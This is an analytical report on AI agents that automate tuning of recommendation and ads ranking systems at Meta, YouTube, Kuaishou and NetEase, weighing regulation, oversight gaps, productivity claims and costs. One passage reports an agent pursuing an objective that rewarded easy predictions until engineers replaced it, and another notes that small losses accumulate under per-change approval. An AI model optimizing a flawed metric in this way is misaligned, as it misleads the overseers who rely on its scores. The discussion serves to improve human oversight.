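The duty to assess risks before deployment is poorly suited to a stream of small changes. The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold for "critical impact", and hardly any single change to a ranking model seems likely to have that much effect. At the rate AgentX achieved at Kuaishou, ten launchable changes in three weeks, a platform would launch more than 170 a year. If each change increased people's exposure to some harmful kind of content by 0.2%, the increases would compound to about 40% over the year.

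Under one reasonable reading of the Act, the platform should assess the agent itself before giving it control over a recommender, since that decision has a much larger effect than any one launch. The platform could then repeat the assessment whenever the accumulated changes exceed a limit. However, the Act does not specify either step, and a company could argue that its yearly assessment already covers routine tuning.

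Yearly audits would catch slow changes only if the company kept enough evidence. The Act requires platforms to keep the documents supporting their risk assessments for at least three years. For agents, a useful record would include the prompts, the rejected candidates and the reason for each approval, as well as the final code.

Early enforcement offers limited guidance. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned X's verification badges, advertising archive and access for researchers. In February 2026, the Commission came closer to recommender design when it preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm from addictive features, including its personalized recommendations. Neither case was about changes written by agents.

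Chinese regulations in force since 2022 are relevant to several of the systems here. They require recommendation services to review their algorithms regularly and forbid models that encourage addiction. Services able to influence public opinion must also register their algorithms and report changes to the registered information within ten working days. An agent's small adjustment might not change that information, so registration alone may give regulators little insight into a model that changes often.

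Ordinary testing can miss discrimination by a model. Even if an advertiser asks to show a housing ad to everyone, a model that predicts who will click can deliver it mostly to one group. In the United States, the Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in housing ads. Meta settled a federal lawsuit over its ad delivery in 2022 and agreed to build a system that compares the sex and estimated race of the people who see a housing ad with those of the eligible audience, and adjusts delivery to reduce the gap. By the end of 2023, the gap had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of covered ads when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race.

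Court supervision of the settlement was due to end in June 2026, but the law still applies. The method also suits agents' work because it measures what the whole system delivers, however many small changes produced the result. A-MLE's breakdowns by ad and user segment would serve the same purpose only if they included the groups the law protects.

### Whether approving each change is enough

The case for relying on checkpoints is strongest when each change is small, easy to identify and easy to reverse. An engineer who approves a ten-line edit behind a switch takes a limited risk, because the edit can be turned off if the live test goes badly. Engineers have long improved ranking models through many small launches, and few companies asked them to justify the combined effect of a year's work. On this view, agents need the same controls as people, with better records.

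Small losses can add up even when every change passes, as they could with CORAL's repeated adjustments and AutoLR's protected metrics. AutoLR's software compares each candidate with the current baseline and allows each protected metric to fall by a small amount, *ε*. After a KEEP, it compares the next candidate with the new baseline, so each metric can fall by *ε* again. The percentages reported for the standard feed correspond to 31 KEEP decisions. If those changes had all built on one another, a protected metric could have fallen by up to 31 times *ε* without any candidate breaking the rule.

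Reversing a change also becomes harder as later changes build on it. Suppose an agent adds a new layer in March and tunes the learning rate to suit it in April. Removing the layer in May would leave a combination that nobody has tested. Twenty changes that engineers can switch on or off separately allow more than a million combinations, so being able to switch off a change doesn't guarantee that it's safe to do so.

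Approving changes one at a time therefore works well against coding errors and sudden harm, but poorly against gradual decline. A second check against a fixed reference version would catch much of that decline. In AutoLR's case, the software could reject any candidate that put a protected metric more than, say, 3*ε* below its level at the last full review. People could review the accumulated changes every 20 launches, or sooner if the metric reached that limit. They would compare the current system with the reference version on live users and re-examine the groups and risks that individual tests were too small to measure.

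## What agents change in output, cost and engineers' work

Published productivity figures for these agents all show large gains, from three times as many model adaptations at Meta to at least ten times as many experiments at YouTube. They measure different things, so the system with the largest multiple isn't necessarily the most productive.

| System | Reported change | What it counts | What it leaves out |
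|---|---|---|---|
| REA (Meta) | Five times as many proposals | Proposals to launch a change, from early adopters | Whether the changes launched |
| A-MLE (Meta) | "Multiple times" the output per engineer | Finished explorations, including failures | The actual number |
| YouTube's agents | About 100 experiments a week, up from 1–10 | Experiments | Launches and extra computing |
| AgentX (Kuaishou) | 3.7 times an engineer's business value | Added time in the app, per worker per week | The time of the people who review ideas and maintain the agents |
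| Meta's ads agents, November 2026 | Three times as many adaptations | Techniques that engineers fitted to further models | The period, and how many launched |

Gao and colleagues count an A-MLE exploration as finished if it ends in either a proposal or a documented failure. Documented failures save later work, but an agent could also finish more explorations by giving up on ideas quickly. They also studied a partly automated setup, in which engineers chose the ideas and scripts helped to launch and evaluate the runs. It raised output less than the agent did, and its offline gains were weaker. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from linking the steps without handoffs, but the partly automated setup also lacked the agent's ideas, which may explain some of the difference.

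An agent can speed up a single step by much more than it speeds up the whole improvement cycle. Rijo reports in *Meta splits one AI agent into 14 specialists after it hallucinated* (2026) that preparing a new column of data for Meta's recommendation systems used to take up to four days and now takes less than an hour. Saving four days would shorten a four-week cycle by about 14%.

### Three engineers for eight models

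Improving one of Meta's ads ranking models used to take two engineers, so eight models would have needed 16. Meta reports that three engineers using REA produced launch proposals for all eight. That is about 5.3 times as many models per engineer, which is close to the post's other figure, that early adopters went from one proposal to five in the same amount of time.

Both figures would overstate the gain if a smaller share of REA's proposals launched. Early adopters may also have had models that suited the agent unusually well.

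The three engineers don't include the people who built REA. The post's acknowledgments list 29 people. If all of them had worked on REA full time, which is unlikely, it would have to serve about 18 models at this rate to save as much labor as it took to build. Meta has dozens of ads ranking models, so REA could still save more labor than that.

The post's other headline result, that REA "doubled average model accuracy over baseline approaches" on six models, is harder to interpret because the post defines neither the accuracy metric nor the baseline. The table shows three possible meanings of the claim for a model that starts with a normalized entropy of 0.800. The starting value and the manual gain are invented.

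| Possible meaning of "doubled" | Normalized entropy with REA |
|---|---|
| The model's error halves | 0.400 |
| The model's advantage over predicting the average rate doubles, from 20% to 40% | 0.600 |
| REA's improvement is twice the manual one, which lowered the figure to 0.798 | 0.796 |

The first two meanings are very unlikely for a mature model. In Li and colleagues' campaign on search suggestions, more than a thousand candidates lowered a similar measure by only 0.0224, and the second meaning would require a drop about nine times as large. The third meaning also fits the phrase "baseline approaches", which suggests a comparison between ways of working. If it is correct, REA's models would be only about 0.25% better than the manual ones in this example.

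Doubling the improvement would still be valuable, but REA might have done so by running more experiments than the engineers did. The post doesn't report whether REA and the engineers had the same computing budget.

### More launches but smaller gains at Kuaishou

*AgentX* compares one of its software workers with an engineer working by hand. The idea counts in this table are derived from the other published figures.

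| Per worker per week | AgentX | Engineer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 42 | 1.6 | 26 |
| Experiments running at once | 12 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Launchable changes | 1.1 | 0.08 | 14 |
| Added time in the app | 0.0623% | 0.0167% | 3.7 |

An AgentX worker produced 26 times as many ideas as an engineer but only 3.7 times as much added app time. One reason is that an engineer's idea was about twice as likely to become a launchable change (5.1% compared with 2.7%). *AgentX* acknowledges its lower rate but argues that the larger number of ideas more than makes up for it.

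The other reason is that the agents' changes had smaller effects. Each launchable change by an engineer added about 0.21% to app time, while each AgentX change to the main feed added about 0.07%. Engineers may take on larger projects, since each engineer produces a launchable change only about once every 12 weeks. Counting launches would therefore greatly overestimate the agents' contribution.

AgentX also needs more live testing for the same benefit. It runs eight times as many experiments, but each one adds only about half as much to the time users spend in the app as an engineer's experiment does.

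The 3.7 compares one software worker with one engineer, so it doesn't measure the gain per engineer. The three workers together added as much app time as about 11 engineers would have. If reviewing their ideas and maintaining the system took four engineers full time, the gain per engineer would be 2.8. *AgentX* doesn't report how much time engineers spent on this work, or how many engineers the comparison is based on.

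The revenue figure of more than RMB 100 million a year comes from two changes to life services and is separate from the 3.7. It is extrapolated to a full year from at most three weeks of results, so it will be too high if the effects fade.

*AgentX* predicts that output will grow almost in proportion to the number of workers because ideas do not compete for a shared resource. Its data suggest that output would grow more slowly, since conflicts over parameters were the main reason for rejecting ideas and more workers would probably cause more conflicts.

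### Meta's November 2026 figures

On November 18, 2026, Meta published an engineering article, "How Meta Uses AI Agents to Scale ML Innovations Across Ads Ranking Models". According to EconoTimes, it describes agents that look for techniques worth applying to more of the company's ads models and rank those techniques for engineers to review. The agents then help adapt each technique, run the experiments and diagnose failures. They choose configurations based on each model's properties and records of millions of earlier training runs, and use new results to decide which experiments to stop.

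Meta reports that median training compute fell to a quarter of its previous level across selected combinations of model and technique, and that engineers handled three times as many adaptations. If every adaptation used a quarter as much compute, three times as many would use 25% less in total.

The total cost could still have risen, because a median doesn't reflect the cost of the most expensive cases. Meta also doesn't identify the combinations it selected or the period it measured, and it calls the results early.

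The agents' changes must pass the same tests as engineers' changes. Each one has to improve predictions within limits on training and operating costs, then produce a statistically significant gain in a live test. The increase in adaptations therefore didn't come from lower launch standards, but Meta doesn't report how many adaptations passed.

The article also reports two larger numbers from an earlier system, in which Meta built models from reusable templates. Once engineers had checked a technique on a template, every model built from that template received it automatically. With this system, Meta shipped more than 5,000 combinations of technique and model over two years and cut the engineering time for each model by 92%.

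The 92% saving from standardizing the models lets an engineer handle 12.5 times as many. With agents, an engineer handles three times as many adaptations, which is a saving of 67% on each. Standardization may therefore have saved more labor than agents have so far, although the two figures measure different work. Multiplying them would be a mistake because the two gains may overlap. Engineers using the templates still had to choose techniques and resolve failures, and agents now help with both.

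### Neglected models and flagship models

Gao and colleagues report that A-MLE's largest gains came on models that had received the least attention from senior engineers. These models can gain the most from techniques that already work elsewhere at Meta, whereas specialists have usually tried the obvious ones on flagship models.

Meta still has specialists adapt techniques by hand for its highest-revenue models, and EconoTimes reports that this produces the strongest results. In a hypothetical case, a specialist's adaptation costs $100,000 and raises a model's revenue by 0.3%, while an agent's costs $10,000 and raises it by 0.2%. The company might then use both methods, because the specialist's larger gain would cover the extra $90,000 only on models with enough revenue.

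| | Flagship model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $5 billion | $50 million |
| First-year benefit after costs, specialist | $14.9 million | $50,000 |
| First-year benefit after costs, agent | $10.0 million | $90,000 |

The specialist is worth almost $5 million more than the agent on the flagship, but the agent is the better choice for the small model. Specialists are also scarce. Meta says it can take more than a year to apply every proven technique to every suitable model, so without an agent, a small model may not be improved at all.

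Large percentage gains on neglected models can be worth little money. In this example, a 1% gain on the small model brings in $500,000 a year, while a 0.1% gain on the flagship brings in $5 million.

Agents can improve heavily tuned models too, as they did on one of YouTube's main surfaces. Meta gives no figures for the specialists' advantage, which might come partly from more time or computing power for each model. Gao and colleagues plan to have A-MLE help design new architectures, with an engineer as "architect-in-chief", so Meta's current division of work may not last.

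### The costs that remain

Language models are a small part of the cost. At YouTube, Wang and colleagues spent about $20,000 on them in six months, or roughly $8 per experiment at 100 experiments a week. At NetEase, AutoLR originally used Claude Opus-class models. After improving the harness, Zhang and colleagues moved routine work to cheaper DeepSeek models, which cost RMB 3–4 (about half a US dollar) per iteration.

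Training costs far more than using the language model. Li and colleagues' campaign used about 360,000 GPU-hours in 31 days, or nearly 500 GPUs running nonstop. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $720,000, roughly 36 times YouTube's language-model bill.

Wang and colleagues point out that a candidate costs the same to train whether a person or an agent proposes it. If an engineer's hour costs $100 and a training run costs $500, for example, an agent can lower the cost of each experiment but increase the total bill by testing more candidates.

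| Per week | Engineers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 10 | 100 |
| Engineers' time, at 5 hours per experiment | $5,000 | $0 |
| Training | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Language models | $0 | $800 |
| **Total** | **$10,000** | **$50,800** |
| **Cost per experiment** | **$1,000** | **$508** |

If the agents' experiments were half as likely to lead to a launch, each launch would cost about as much as before. The company would get five times as many launches for five times the money, which is worthwhile only if the extra launches are valuable enough. Wang and colleagues' figure of zero for engineers' time leaves out the work that people still do at the start and end of the process.

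Agents can also reduce computing costs. YouTube's agent made training eight times faster, so ten times as many candidates might need only 25% more machine time. The agents Gligorijevic describes choose a ranking model's inputs in just 10 to 25 trials, within limits on computing. A final step that removes less useful inputs cut the cost of preparing data by 2.3% with no measurable harm. The saving lasts as long as the model is in use.

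Live traffic and reviewers' time are harder to expand than computing power, which a company can rent. It can run A/B tests only on the users it has, and a bad candidate gives some of them worse recommendations during the test. Each additional proposal also needs someone qualified to check it.

The harness also needs regular maintenance. When engineers rename a table or change a launch procedure, someone has to update every instruction that depends on it, including those for each specialist agent in Rath and colleagues' data-column system.

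Companies can spread this cost by using the same harness in several places. YouTube's agents adapted to a second surface, with different data and inputs, within their first few iterations. NetEase has extended AutoLR to search and user growth, and each has completed one launch review with positive live results. Its work on commercial recommendations has produced only offline gains so far.

### Directing experiments instead of running them

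AutoLR is now NetEase's main way of making routine changes to the two feeds where the system was first used. Zhang and colleagues report that engineers set the objective and the evaluation rules, maintain the agents' knowledge of the app, and step in when a failure is ambiguous or the business's needs change.

Li and colleagues describe a similar change from "hypothesis executor" to "research director". Their engineers intervened in several ways while developing the system:

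- After the agent failed in all eight of its attempts to tune the optimizer, an engineer redirected it toward the model's architecture.
- When progress stalled, engineers suggested ideas, such as using transformers to process information about content.
- Engineers replaced the first campaign's objective, which had rewarded easy predictions.
- They shortened the early phase of training, in which the learning rate gradually rises, from 300,000 steps to 200,000 so that candidates would remain practical to deploy.

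The agent kept running during these interventions and used the new instructions in its next round. It sometimes corrected itself, but not reliably. In one case, it removed a harmful change only after 18 more experiments.

Li and colleagues argue that directing agents requires deeper expertise than running experiments does. The third intervention supports this claim, because the agent's scores were rising and only someone who understood how people use search would have seen that the goal was wrong. But engineers have usually gained this understanding by running experiments. If agents run nearly all of them, new engineers will get less practice. Meta's manual work on its highest-revenue models could preserve some of that training if junior engineers take part.

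Kuaishou expects its engineers to split into two groups, one working with the agents on recommendation changes and the other improving the agents and their language models. *AgentX* describes an early example from life services, where the team trained a separate agent to identify interests that the current recommendations were missing. It inferred that one user would be interested in car ads because the person worked as a driver and had searched for vehicle prices. AgentX turned such suggestions into working controls, and revenue rose by 4.7% in a large group of users, though the paper gives no confidence interval.

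There is little evidence yet about how these agents affect the number of jobs. Meta gives the clearest staffing figure, which is that three engineers using REA handled work on eight models that would once have required 16 engineers. But Meta doesn't say that 16 people were doing that work before. If some of the models had been neglected, REA made it possible to do work that nobody was doing, and fewer than 13 engineers became available for other projects.
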